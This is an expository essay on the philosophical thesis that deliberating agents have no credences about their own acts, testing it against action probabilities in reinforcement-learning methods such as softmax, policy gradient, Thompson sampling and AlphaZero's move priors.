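# Do learning agents have credences about their own acts? Stochastic policies, self-models and the no-act-credence thesis

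## The thesis that a deliberating agent has no credence about its own acts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. On the standard account, the agent needs a view of how good each possible outcome would be and degrees of belief about which outcomes will come about. Most of these beliefs concern matters outside the agent, such as the weather, prices or other people's plans. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether agents can also have degrees of belief about their own acts while deliberating, for example whether someone still making up her mind about taking the train can be 70 per cent confident that she will take it.

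The no-act-credence thesis says that a deliberating agent cannot, or at least should not, have credences about her own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued for it with particular persistence. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) proposed as a principle that no adequate model of a decision contains, explicitly or implicitly, the decision maker's probabilities for her own acts. Levi (2007) defended the thesis, which he had held since the 1980s, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, whose title repeats his slogan for it. Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, also counts Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, and Haim Gaifman among its defenders.

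Learning machines seem to be counterexamples to this thesis. A program that has learned a game by trial and error often computes a number for each move, say 0.7 for one and 0.3 for another, and picks a move at random with those probabilities. A language model computes such a number for every possible next piece of text. Whether any of these numbers is a belief about what the machine will do depends on what counts as such a belief, and on why Spohn and Levi thought a deliberating agent has none.

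### Credence, options and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that responds to evidence and that an agent uses to evaluate its options. An option is something the agent can bring about by choosing it, and deliberation is comparing options and settling on one. An act credence is the agent's credence that it will take a particular option among those it is now choosing between.

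The worth of an option is its expected value. To find it, the agent takes each way things might turn out, multiplies its value by the credence that things will turn out that way if the agent does the act, and adds up the results:

EV(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the credence in S on the supposition that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds. Suppose a traveller values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0. She thinks she will be late with probability 0.2 if she takes the train and 0.6 if she drives. The expected value is then 8 for the train and 4 for the car. The calculation uses her credence that she will be late if she takes the train, but not her credence that she will take the train. Much of the dispute depends on this omission.

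Credences can be measured only if they have some connection with behaviour. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) recounts the classic connection, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. He held that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which its owner is prepared to act on it. Ramsey thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since anyone who walks to the station is gambling that a train will run. Literal bets make the idea exact. A bet has a price and a stake, which is the sum it pays if won. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) gives the example of an agent who is equally willing to buy and to sell, for 90, a bet with a stake of 200. The agent's betting rate for the event is the price divided by the stake, which is 90/200 or 0.45, and on the usual assumptions its credence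 is also 0.45.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that the slogan conflates. The weak thesis is that an agent in a situation of choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero" to its options. The strong thesis is that it "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them. A traveller who is 70 per cent confident that she will take the train while still deciding whether to do so satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one.

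Levi accepts the strong thesis more or less as Rabinowicz words it but thinks the weak one needs repair. Taken literally, the weak thesis is trivially false, because an agent choosing between train and car can be certain that it will take one or the other. Probability zero also differs from impossibility. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet a sequence in which it doesn't remains possible. Levi's own weak thesis therefore requires each option to be a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. In his strong thesis, no single option has a credence, and neither does any group of options short of the whole set.

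The weak thesis has intuitive support. A person who is certain that she will not resign does not seem to be deciding whether to resign. The thesis is still open to challenge, since she may be certain that she won't resign and yet be able to. The strong thesis is more surprising, because it rules out even a tentative opinion about what one will do.

Two limits make the thesis less radical. It applies only to unconditional credences, so the traveller may still have a credence that she will be late if she drives. As Levi understands it, the thesis also applies only to the choice the agent is currently making, so the agent may forecast what it will do next month just as it forecasts what a neighbour will do.

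The thesis does spread in another direction, however, as Spohn pointed out. If the traveller has no credence that she will take the train, she can have none for anything that depends on whether she takes it. Suppose she put her overall credence in being late at 0.3. Together with the conditional figures of 0.2 and 0.6, that fixes her credence in taking the train:

P(train) = (0.3 − 0.6) / (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.75

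So the strong thesis forbids her an overall credence in being late for as long as she is deciding how to travel.

### Spohn's argument that act credences are useless

Spohn thought almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one "can actualize as he pleases". He offered two arguments for this view, and the simpler one starts from the formula for expected value. How much an agent likes an act depends on what it expects to result from the act and how much it likes those results. The agent then does what it likes most, "be its probability as it may", so a probability for the act would not affect the decision. An observer could not recover that probability from the agent's choices or preferences either, and Spohn held that a decision model should contain only attitudes that can be recovered from them.

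People do say things like "it's very unlikely that I shall wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn reads this as a forecast about the speaker's circumstances. She doubts that she will face a situation where shorts would be the best choice, because she doubts that the winter will be warm or that anyone will pay her 1,000 marks to wear them. He says the remark is out of place once she has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

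Opponents of the thesis concede part of this. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes James Joyce, who defends act credences, agreeing that they "wash out" when an agent calculates expected values. Joyce also thinks it is always fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. The essay describes an exception, in which an agent who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to care what he himself expects to do.

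The thesis conflicts with some well-known theories. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions and assigns probabilities to all of them, and Spohn rejected it for that reason. In game theory, Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium as a solution concept assumes that all players start from the same probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. Levi thinks the thesis undermines both. Rabinowicz thinks the consequences are less severe, because Jeffrey's theory could be revised to keep probabilities for consequences given acts but assign none to the acts themselves. He admits, though, that he does not know how Aumann's assumption could be relaxed.

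### Levi's betting argument

Levi's argument assumes the link between credence and betting and tries to derive an unacceptable result from it. Levi uses letters for the quantities, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose an agent can do *a*, worth 10 to it, or *b*, worth 6. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1 if the agent does *a*, at a price of 0.99. The agent can combine either act with buying or refusing the bet, so it has four options.

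| | Refuse the bet | Take the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do *a* | 10 | 10 + 1 − 0.99 = 10.01 |
| Do *b* | 6 | 6 − 0.99 = 5.01 |

The best of the four options is to do *a* and take the bet. This is also true at any other price below 1, and at a price of exactly 1 the agent loses nothing by accepting. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. The rate would still be 1 if *b* were worth 9.99, because the size of the gap in value between the acts makes no difference.

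If the betting rate is the agent's credence, the agent has credence 1 that it will do *a*. Levi takes this to be full certainty, because the fair price equals the whole stake, without even an infinitesimal discount. But if the agent is certain it will do *a*, then *b* is not a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis *b* is not an option, and only *a* remains. The same argument applies to any pair of options of which one is better. An agent with such credences therefore has as options only the acts that the rules of rational choice would have approved anyway, and the rules exclude none of them. Levi thinks an account of rational choice must at least sometimes exclude an act the agent could have done, so he rejects the supposition that the agent has such credences.

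Rabinowicz noticed that the reasoning seems to have an absurd consequence when options tie. If *a* and *b* are equally good, the agent should be just as willing to do *a* with a full-price bet on *a* as to do *b* with a full-price bet on *b*, which would give each act a probability of 1. Levi agreed that this would be absurd but denied that it follows, because in a tie the agent's preferences fix only the betting rate for "*a* or *b*", which is 1, not the rates for each act separately.

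A bet on the less attractive act raises a different problem. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet on *b* with a stake of 10 and a price of 5. Winning would bring a net gain of 5, so doing *b* is now worth 11, and the agent should take the bet and do *b*. With a stake of 4 and a price of 2, doing *b* is worth only 8, and the agent should turn the bet down and do *a*. Yet the price is half the stake in both cases, so an agent that had a stable credence in *b* and bet according to it would treat the two offers alike. Whether the agent should take the bet depends instead on whether the net gain exceeds 4, the amount by which *a* was ahead.

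Spohn's second argument is that an agent's readiness to bet on an act depends "only on his gain" and never on the odds. Unlike a bet on rain, which doesn't change the chance of rain, a bet on *b* changes the value of *b* and so changes the act that the bet was meant to measure. Liu and Price trace this failure to Ramsey's method itself. When an agent controls the outcome, a side bet on its own act is just a bonus for doing it, so the agent's response reveals only its preferences, not its expectations.

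Levi held that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its own options while it deliberates, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He was correcting Rabinowicz, who had taken him and Spohn to hold that act credences are contradictory. In Levi's view, the agent must not use these probabilities to determine expected values or fair bets. Since he regarded that use as the whole point of having credences, he saw no reason to keep act credences.

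### Rabinowicz on bets and beliefs

Rabinowicz objects to the step from the table to the betting rate. The table shows that the agent is willing to do *a* and take the bet together, but it does not follow that the agent is willing to take the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but if she has some doubt whether she will swerve, she should not accelerate. Similarly, suppose the agent sees a 5 per cent chance that it will do *b* after buying the bet at 0.99. The bet by itself then has an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.99, which is a loss of 0.04, so the agent should decline it.

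Levi replied that the doubt does not arise in the situation he described. Taking the bet and doing *a* is a single option there, and having an option means being sure that choosing it will bring it about. If the bet is instead a separate option, the agent is choosing only whether to bet and does not control whether it will do *a*. Levi accepts that the agent can then have a credence about doing *a*, as a spectator of its own conduct.

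The reply is fair when applied to the table, but it makes the betting argument weaker than it first appeared. Levi says that a betting rate obtained in the middle of deliberation, if there is one, does not reveal a degree of belief. Rabinowicz agrees, and concludes that credences and betting rates can differ. Alan Hájek gives a persuasive example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would change his chance of falling asleep, so it can't measure the credence he already had.

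Rabinowicz designed a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent promises to trade a bet on its act at a stated price, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the stake is 10 and the agent's credence in the act is 0.7. At a price of 6 it would lose 1 on average if it had to sell, and at a price of 8 it would lose 1 on average if it had to buy. An agent that guards against the worse of the two cases accepts only at 7, so the price it accepts reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that the design is fragile. The agent must have no idea which side it will be on, and a different rule for choosing under such uncertainty, including Levi's own, can lead it to refuse altogether. Still, the design shows that an act credence could in principle have some connection with betting.

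None of this affects the uselessness argument, which does not rely on bets. Rabinowicz gives three answers to it. First, a harmless credence need not be removed, even if it is useless. Second, it may be useful, because an agent that thinks it is very unlikely to choose some unappealing option can avoid examining that option closely. Third, credences and inclinations may influence each other as deliberation proceeds. Spohn told him in private correspondence that the last two answers concern the process of deliberation, and that decision theory is not a theory of that process. This separation looks reasonable for a human decision maker, but it is harder to maintain for a machine, because anyone can inspect the program by which it chooses an act and see what role each number plays.

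### Hájek on gaps and self-knowledge

Hájek objects to what the thesis implies. Suppose a diner will choose between red and white wine at seven o'clock. In the afternoon she idly gives herself a one-half chance of choosing red, which Levi allows. The thesis implies that she loses this credence when she starts to deliberate at seven, and that she has a credence again a minute later, once she has decided. Neither change fits the standard rule that credences should be revised in the light of new evidence, since starting to deliberate gives her no evidence about which wine she will choose.

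The gaps in an agent's credences also extend from its acts to propositions connected with them, for the reason Spohn gave. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he may not have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he may not have one that she will worry. The diner also seems able to judge, while deliberating, that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a glass of petrol.

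Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are commonplace. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new, and afterwards she paces the garden thinking it over. It would now be misleading to report her as 75 per cent confident, but she has no new credence yet, like a satnav that is recalculating a route. They regard deliberation as another kind of updating, which leaves the same sort of gap. The comparison largely answers the objection that such gaps are unacceptable. It gives less support to the thesis itself, because whether there is a gap during a calculation depends on how the system carries it out. Liu and Price acknowledge that a system might keep its old credence until the new one is ready, and the stronger part of their case is that a deliberator answers "what will I do?" by asking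 what to do.

Hájek's other main objection is that a deliberating agent has more evidence about her choice than anyone else does. An onlooker may predict the diner's choice from her past orders. The diner knows those orders too, and she can also notice that she is leaning slightly towards the red. "You get to make the news," Hájek writes, and she gets to know it before anyone else. It would be odd if she were the only person not allowed an opinion about what she will choose. Hájek also imagines someone who studies a file on an unnamed agent, forms a view of what that agent will probably do, and then discovers that the file is about herself. The discovery seems to give her no reason to abandon that view.

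Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), takes a compromise position on which an agent can have credences about her own acts while deliberating, but they play a different role there. She compares two people who hope to run a marathon. One has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. The other is sure to train but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the entry lottery. A bookmaker would quote the same odds on both, but only the second runner should treat the figure as a plain fact about her prospects, because the first runner can control whether she sticks to her training, while nobody can control the lottery. The first runner can still use her poor record to plan, for example by finding people to train with.

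One of Hájek's replies to Levi's argument about vacuous rules may be his most telling for artificial agents. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally has to find out which option is rational, and until it does, the inferior options remain open. In the example with *a* and *b*, the values 10 and 6 were given from the start, so an agent that knows them has finished the comparison and would naturally bet on the result. An agent still working out the values is deliberating, and it has no such fixed betting rate. An ideal reasoner who saw all the answers at once would never need to deliberate, but actual machines, like people, take time to calculate.

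### Policies, self-models and four tests

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system observes its situation at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system so that it collects more reward over time. The system's policy is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. A policy is stochastic if some of these probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The system acts on a stochastic policy by sampling. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes left if the number is below 0.7. Some systems also contain an environment model, which predicts what the system will observe given its actions. A few contain a self-model, which predicts the system's own actions.

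An action probability need not be anyone's belief. If a system's policy assigns 0.7 to going left and its random numbers are good, 0.7 is the objective chance that it goes left, whatever anyone believes. The system may or may not also have a credence about which way it will go. Liu and Price illustrate the difference with two imaginary creatures that decide by tossing something inside themselves. One tosses a coin while its processor keeps running, so it can be 50 per cent confident of going left while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin and has to unplug its processor and toss that, so it also moves at random but has no opinions at all during the toss, including about which way it will move.

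Hájek would add that an agent which learns the chance of its own act ought to adopt that chance as its credence. Spohn and Levi could reply that when a system uses a random number to select its direction, its option is to randomize, and going left is an event it waits for. Spohn counts as acts only things under the agent's complete control, and the system does not control the result of the draw. Whether this describes a particular machine depends on where in the machine the decision is made.

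The dispute supplies four tests for any state of a machine that looks like an act credence.

1. The state tracks evidence about what the system will do. If the system gets new information that bears on its coming act, the state changes accordingly. A number that merely causes the act, and would stay the same whatever the system learned about its own behaviour, fails.

2. The state helps to fix expected values or bets. This is the role that Ramsey and Levi treat as essential to credence. Hájek regards it as secondary and thinks the main job of a credence is to register uncertainty, so a state that fails here and passes elsewhere is what Levi would call idle, and Hájek would still count it as a credence.

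3. The system holds the state while it is still deciding on the same act. A forecast made beforehand does not count, nor does one about some later choice, because Levi allows both. A figure left over from before the deliberation began, like Miss Marple's 75 per cent, does not count either unless the system still relies on it.

4. The state belongs to the system that decides. An accurate forecast by an outside observer is no threat to the thesis, and a forecasting program that someone carries in her pocket is still an outside observer. With machines built from several parts, it takes some argument to say which parts make up the system that decides.

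## Action probabilities in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learners are a good place to start applying these tests, because anyone who reads the program can see how it computes and uses each action probability.

Many such programs choose actions based on estimated values. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, distinguishes a reward, which the learner receives immediately, from a value, the total future reward it can expect from a state or an action if it follows a given policy. Grinding coffee beans brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value because it leads to a cup of coffee. The learner estimates values from experience, so if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never correct an estimate that was too low for another action. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* describes several remedies, some of which make the learner act partly at random.

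### Softmax, epsilon-greedy and policy gradient

Softmax selection gives every action some probability and gives more to the actions with higher estimates. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the learner takes a with probability

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how random the behaviour is. Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for going left and 0.5 for going right. At a temperature of 0.5 the learner goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. At a temperature of 0.25 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The learner has found out nothing between the two calculations. Its designers have changed a setting, and they often program the temperature to fall as training goes on, so that the probability of the better action climbs on a timetable.

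This already makes it doubtful that 0.73 is a credence. Now suppose the learner's random-number generator fails and returns only numbers below 0.5, so every draw falls below 0.73. The learner then always goes left, but as long as its value estimates stay the same, the formula still yields 0.73, however often the learner has observed itself going left. The number therefore fails the first test. It works as an instruction to the sampler, so when behaviour departs from it, the sampler needs repair.

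The same formula can express a credence when an onlooker uses it to predict someone else's choices. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the tension between taking the best action and giving the others a chance also arises in interpreting observed decisions. An onlooker might assume that a person chooses by softmax and estimate her temperature from her past choices. If she turned out to be more erratic than expected, the onlooker would raise the estimate and change the forecast for her next choice. The onlooker therefore treats the temperature as a hypothesis about her behaviour, whereas the learner's own temperature is a fixed part of the mechanism that selects its actions.

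Epsilon-greedy selection is a cruder method in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the one with the higher estimate with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Only the order of the estimates matters, so these probabilities would be the same if the estimates were 1.0 and 0.99. Here too, designers commonly reduce the randomness over time.

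Policy-gradient methods don't need value estimates. The learner stores an adjustable preference for each action, turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, acts, and adjusts the preferences according to the reward. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, a reward R changes the preference for the action just taken, a, by αR(1 − π(a)) and the preference for every other action b by −αRπ(b), where α is the step size. Suppose left and right each start with probability 0.5 and α is 0.4. If the learner goes left and receives a reward of 1, the probability of left rises to 0.60. If the reward is −1, it falls to 0.40, and if the reward is 0, it stays at 0.5.

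Experience changes a policy-gradient probability through the rewards that follow actions. An observer who had just seen the learner go left ten times in a row would have some reason to expect it to go left again. But the learner's own probability of going left stays the same if those ten moves brought no reward, and falls if they brought penalties.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is the hardest case for distinguishing action probabilities from credences, because the action probability exactly equals a credence. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) traces the method to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The method addresses the bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines, or arms, to play without knowing their payout rates.

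Take two arms that either pay or don't. At the start the agent regards every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm. It plays arm one once and wins. By Bayes' rule, its probability density for arm one's rate x becomes 2x, which favours high rates, while its density for arm two stays flat. For any particular x, the probability that arm two's rate is lower is just x. Averaging over arm one's possible rates gives the agent's credence that arm one is better:

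∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

The agent can choose an arm without computing this integral. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and then takes the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. In this example, it draws one rate for each arm, perhaps 0.62 for arm one and 0.48 for arm two, and plays the arm with the higher rate. The probability that arm one's drawn rate is higher is given by the same integral, so the agent plays arm one with probability 2/3.

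The credence of 2/3 is an ordinary Bayesian credence, but it is about which arm is better, not which arm the agent will play. It matches the probability of playing that arm only because of the sampling rule. An agent with the same evidence but a different rule could play the arm with a different probability.

| Rule | Credence that arm one is better | Chance of playing arm one |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 2/3 | 2/3 |
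| Always play the arm with the higher expected payout | 2/3 | 1 |
| Try every untested arm first | 2/3 | 0 |

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the same contrast between Thompson sampling and picking the action with the highest expected return. In this case, that action is arm one, with an expected payout of 2/3 against 1/2.

The two quantities also change with different evidence. If the agent learns that the lever on arm two has jammed, it should be certain that it won't play arm two, but it has learned nothing about which arm pays better. Once it has pulled the lever on arm one, it can be certain that it has played arm one, but its credence that arm one is better is still 2/3, at least until it sees whether the machine pays out.

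Programmers can make mistakes by losing track of this difference. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses systems that generate their own actions and then treat those actions as evidence. Suppose a system has watched experts who knew which arm was better. When one of those experts plays arm one, that is strong evidence that arm one is better. If the system now picks arm one at random and updates as though an expert had picked it, it becomes confident that arm one is better without any evidence. The paper calls this self-delusion. The system avoids it by treating its own action as an intervention from outside the model, so that it learns from what follows the action and not from the action itself.

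In a passage that Hájek discusses, Ramsey similarly says that a person's present choice is, for that person, irrelevant to any past event. The cure for self-delusion applies this idea in practice. But it doesn't establish the no-act-credence thesis, since a system can avoid drawing conclusions about the past from its act and still have an opinion about how likely the act is.

A learner can also arrive at 2/3 without deriving it from a credence. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, discusses a simple learning program called projective simulation. In a game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the program has to block the move without being told what the arrows mean. Each link between an arrow and a response starts with a weight of 1, and a reward adds 1 to the link just used. The program picks a response with probability proportional to its weight.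 After one successful block, the probability of repeating it is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. After n successes in a row it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is also what Thompson sampling gives for an arm that has won n times out of n against an untried one. If the first try fails instead, Thompson sampling lowers the probability of repeating it from 1/2 to 1/3, because a loss is evidence about the arm. In the basic version of projective simulation, the probability stays at 1/2, because a failed block earns no reward and changes no weights.

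### Having a chance and believing in it

A learner could still also have a credence about its own act, since it could find out the chance of the act and adopt it, as Hájek thinks it should. He relies on the Principal Principle, from a 1980 paper by David Lewis. Roughly, the principle is that someone who knows the chance of an event and has no better information should make that chance her credence. Hájek extends the argument to any forecaster the agent trusts. If an engineer who had inspected the program told the agent that it would go left with probability 0.73, the agent would have the same reason to adopt that figure.

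An ordinary softmax learner does nothing of the kind. It passes 0.73 to the sampler and makes no forecast with it. But it would be easy to build a robot that did. Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot's chance of slipping is 0.1 if it goes left and 0.4 if it goes right. Before moving, it can pay 1.5 to switch on a grip that prevents slipping, and a slip costs 10. If it reads its own policy at a temperature of 0.5, it can calculate

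P(slip) = 0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.18

The expected loss from slipping is then 1.8, so the robot should buy the grip. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of a slip falls to about 0.14 and the expected loss to 1.4, so the robot should not buy it.

The robot's 0.73 is much closer to an act credence than the output of the softmax formula alone. The robot uses it to calculate an expected value, and if the robot also checks its generator for faults, the number changes with evidence about what the robot will do. The same machine does both the forecasting and the choosing. But it is doubtful whether the robot is still deciding, because it has finished comparing left with right and only has to make the random draw.

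Liu and Price's example of two imaginary coin-tossing creatures concerns this last stage. Partial Dice Head keeps its processor running, so it can go on weighing evidence while the coin is in the air. It can adjust its credence if something inside it might be biasing the coin. Total Dice Head unplugs its processor and tosses that instead of a coin, so it can't consider evidence during the toss.

Liu and Price use the second machine to illustrate one way the thesis might be true of people. If making a choice took up all of a person's attention, she could not consider at the same time what she was likely to choose. This limit would come from how people happen to work, and an agent built differently could lack it, so Liu and Price don't rest their whole case on it.

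Real learning programs are hard to place on either side. A simple program on a single processor resembles Total Dice Head in that it does nothing else while the sampler draws its random number. But the robot's stored figure of 0.73 stays in memory throughout and is available once the draw is over. Hájek points out that a person can have a credence without attending to it. By that standard, the robot keeps its credence during the pause in processing. Total Dice Head supports the thesis only if unplugging the processor also wipes or disables what it had stored.

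### Whether the option is the randomisation

A better reply for defenders of the thesis is that the robot's option is to randomise with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Levi distinguishes the points in a decision problem where the agent chooses from those where chance determines what happens. Going left would be a chance outcome, and the robot can have a credence about that outcome, as a gambler can about a roulette wheel, without having a credence about its choice to randomise.

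Someone who deliberately tosses a coin to settle a tie does seem to have credences about what she will do. Hájek uses a diner who picks her wine this way as a counterexample to Levi, since she must assign a credence of one half to choosing each wine. But she has decided to let the coin settle it and is no longer deliberating about the wine.

The reply also applies to epsilon-greedy selection, in which the learner settles on the action with the highest estimate and the program occasionally overrides it. A forecast of a 5 per cent chance of being overridden is therefore not a forecast of what the learner will choose. Hájek mentions a similar idea from game theory, the trembling hand, in which each player allows for a small probability that she will make a move by mistake.

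Softmax fits less well, because no step of the program chooses the randomisation. The learner estimates the values of going left and going right, but it doesn't compare different mixtures of the two. If it did, it would prefer always going left, which is worth 1.0 by its own estimates, whereas the mixture of 0.73 and 0.27 is worth 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.865.

A defender could answer that the mixture is the right choice for an agent that values variety. More precisely, the softmax probabilities give the highest total of expected value plus τ times the entropy, which measures how evenly a mixture spreads its probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the softmax mixture scores about 1.16 on this total, while going left for certain scores 1.0. Some learning methods include such an entropy bonus in their objective, but the plain softmax learner never calculates the combined score. Even if the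 mixture would be the best choice for the learner, it doesn't follow that the learner chose it.

Policy-gradient learning does select the mixture, since every update pushes the probabilities in a direction that tends to bring more reward. But this selection takes place over thousands of earlier trials, and when the learner acts, it uses the probabilities it already has. Räz would count those probabilities as the learner's own because it learned them rather than having them preset by designers. That seems a reasonable account of ownership, but owning a disposition doesn't make it an option the learner can choose. People also have habits of their own that they never chose, and someone who predicts her next act from her habits is not predicting the result of a lottery she decided to enter.

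A defender of the thesis can describe softmax and policy-gradient learners in two ways. The defender can say that the action is still the learner's choice, made by a noisy procedure. But then a learner that read its own policy could have a credence about that choice until the draw settled it, and the reply from randomised options fails. Alternatively, the defender can say that the learner chooses nothing at the moment of the draw. This avoids the counterexample, but it requires denying that these learners deliberate at that point.

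Thompson sampling complicates matters further because it randomises before it compares. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, then picks the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. Because this last step involves no chance, it would be odd to describe the agent's option as a lottery over arms. The comparison is almost instant with two arms but can take much longer in tasks with many steps. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension of the method to such tasks, called posterior sampling. In a typical version, the agent draws a complete hypothetical environment and then works out a plan for it. If the agent also forecast its own behaviour, it could reasonably keep its pre-draw probabilities for its first action while it was planning, because it would not yet know which action the plan favoured. It would then be in the position of Hájek's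 agent, who hasn't finished working out which option is best. The algorithm itself makes no such forecast and doesn't need one, and this part of the example favours Spohn.

### What the probabilities do in learning

Learning algorithms often use action probabilities for more than sampling. Expected SARSA, one of the value-based methods that *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* lists, uses them to work out what an action is worth. After taking an action, receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the learner moves its estimate for the action towards

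r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a discount for later rewards. The sum is the value the learner expects from its next action, averaged over the actions it might take.

The learner's randomness can therefore make a route less attractive. Suppose a path runs along a cliff, where the safe action is worth 1 and stepping over the edge is worth −10. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 will step over the edge with probability 0.05, so being on the path is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If a longer route inland is worth 0.8, the learner should take that route. A method that assumed the best action at every later step would value the cliff path at 1 and choose it.

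Here a probability for the learner's own act helps to determine an expected value, as the second test requires. But the act is still in the future when the learner chooses its route, so Levi would allow the credence. When the learner reaches the cliff, it compares 1 with −10, and neither value depends on the figure of 0.05.

Many policy-gradient learners also estimate the value of the state they are in, averaged over the actions they might take there. This comes closer to what Levi and Spohn forbid. With left worth 1.0 and right worth 0.5, and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the state is worth 0.865. Anyone who knows all three values can recover the probability of going left:

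(0.865 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.73

The traveller's overall credence in being late revealed her credence in taking the train in the same way. The learner uses the average after acting, to judge whether the action did better or worse than usual. A result of 1.0 is 0.135 above the average, so the learner makes left more likely in later choices, and a result of 0.5 is 0.365 below it, so the learner makes right less likely. As Levi would expect, the average is of no use for the current choice, since the learner doesn't need it to rank left above right.

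Importance weights deal with past actions. They let a learner estimate how well one policy would do from records collected under another. Suppose the records come from a policy with a temperature of 0.5 and the learner wants to evaluate the policy at 0.25. The cooler policy would go left more often, so the learner multiplies each result from going left by 0.88/0.73, or about 1.2, and each result from going right by 0.12/0.27, or about 0.44. The weighted average is 0.94, which is what the cooler policy would earn. The learner already knows which actions it took, so its credence in each of them is 1. The 0.73 is the chance of going left at the time of action, which is consistent with the thesis.

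One possible use of an action's probability, which Rabinowicz suggested, is to guide how much thought to give the action while deciding whether to take it. Game-playing programs work in much this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network that assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. A search then explores how the game might continue, devoting more effort to moves with higher probabilities, and the program generally plays the move it has explored most. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the share of the search that each move received. The network has in effect learned to forecast the outcome of the program's own deliberation, and the program uses the forecast while it deliberates.

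This probability is a better candidate for an act credence than any of the sampling probabilities. It is still not quite what Levi had in mind, because the program doesn't multiply a move's value by the probability that it will play the move. Instead, it uses the probability to choose which lines of play to examine, and estimates the move's value from the positions it reaches. Spohn could say, as he said to Rabinowicz, that this belongs to the process of deliberation and not to decision theory. But the probability is still useful, because the program can examine only a tiny fraction of possible games and depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

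### Whether simple learners deliberate

The no-act-credence thesis applies only to agents that deliberate, and some learners may be too simple to qualify. Huw Price raised this problem with Milburn and Shrapnel, who describe a "causal agent" in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020). This agent is a physical machine with sensors, actuators, a memory and a learning component. They aim to show how such a machine could come to represent causes and effects.

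In one example, the machine has two actuators, each set to 0 or 1. The world returns 1 if the settings differ and 0 if they match. The machine has to find this rule among the sixteen that turn two binary inputs into one binary output. It tries settings at random, runs the same settings through an internal emulator that applies its current guess, and compares the emulator's output with what the sensor recorded. If the two differ, it changes the guess. It stops searching when the guess matches the world every time.

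An outside observer would give each of the four possible settings a probability of 1/4. Milburn and Shrapnel ask whether the machine could assign probabilities to its own actions, and they think this question exposes a deficiency in their model. Because the settings are random, Milburn and Shrapnel find it hard to claim that the machine controls them. It controls only how the emulator responds, which they say "might be called deliberation". They conclude that their model is "too simple to ground the concept of agential volition".

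They are right to leave the question open, but their suggestion about the emulator needs a qualification. The emulator determines which rule the machine accepts, so if the machine deliberates at all, it deliberates about what to believe. It does not compare pairs of settings as possible acts. Because the machine does not deliberate about its acts, it is neither an example of the thesis nor a counterexample.

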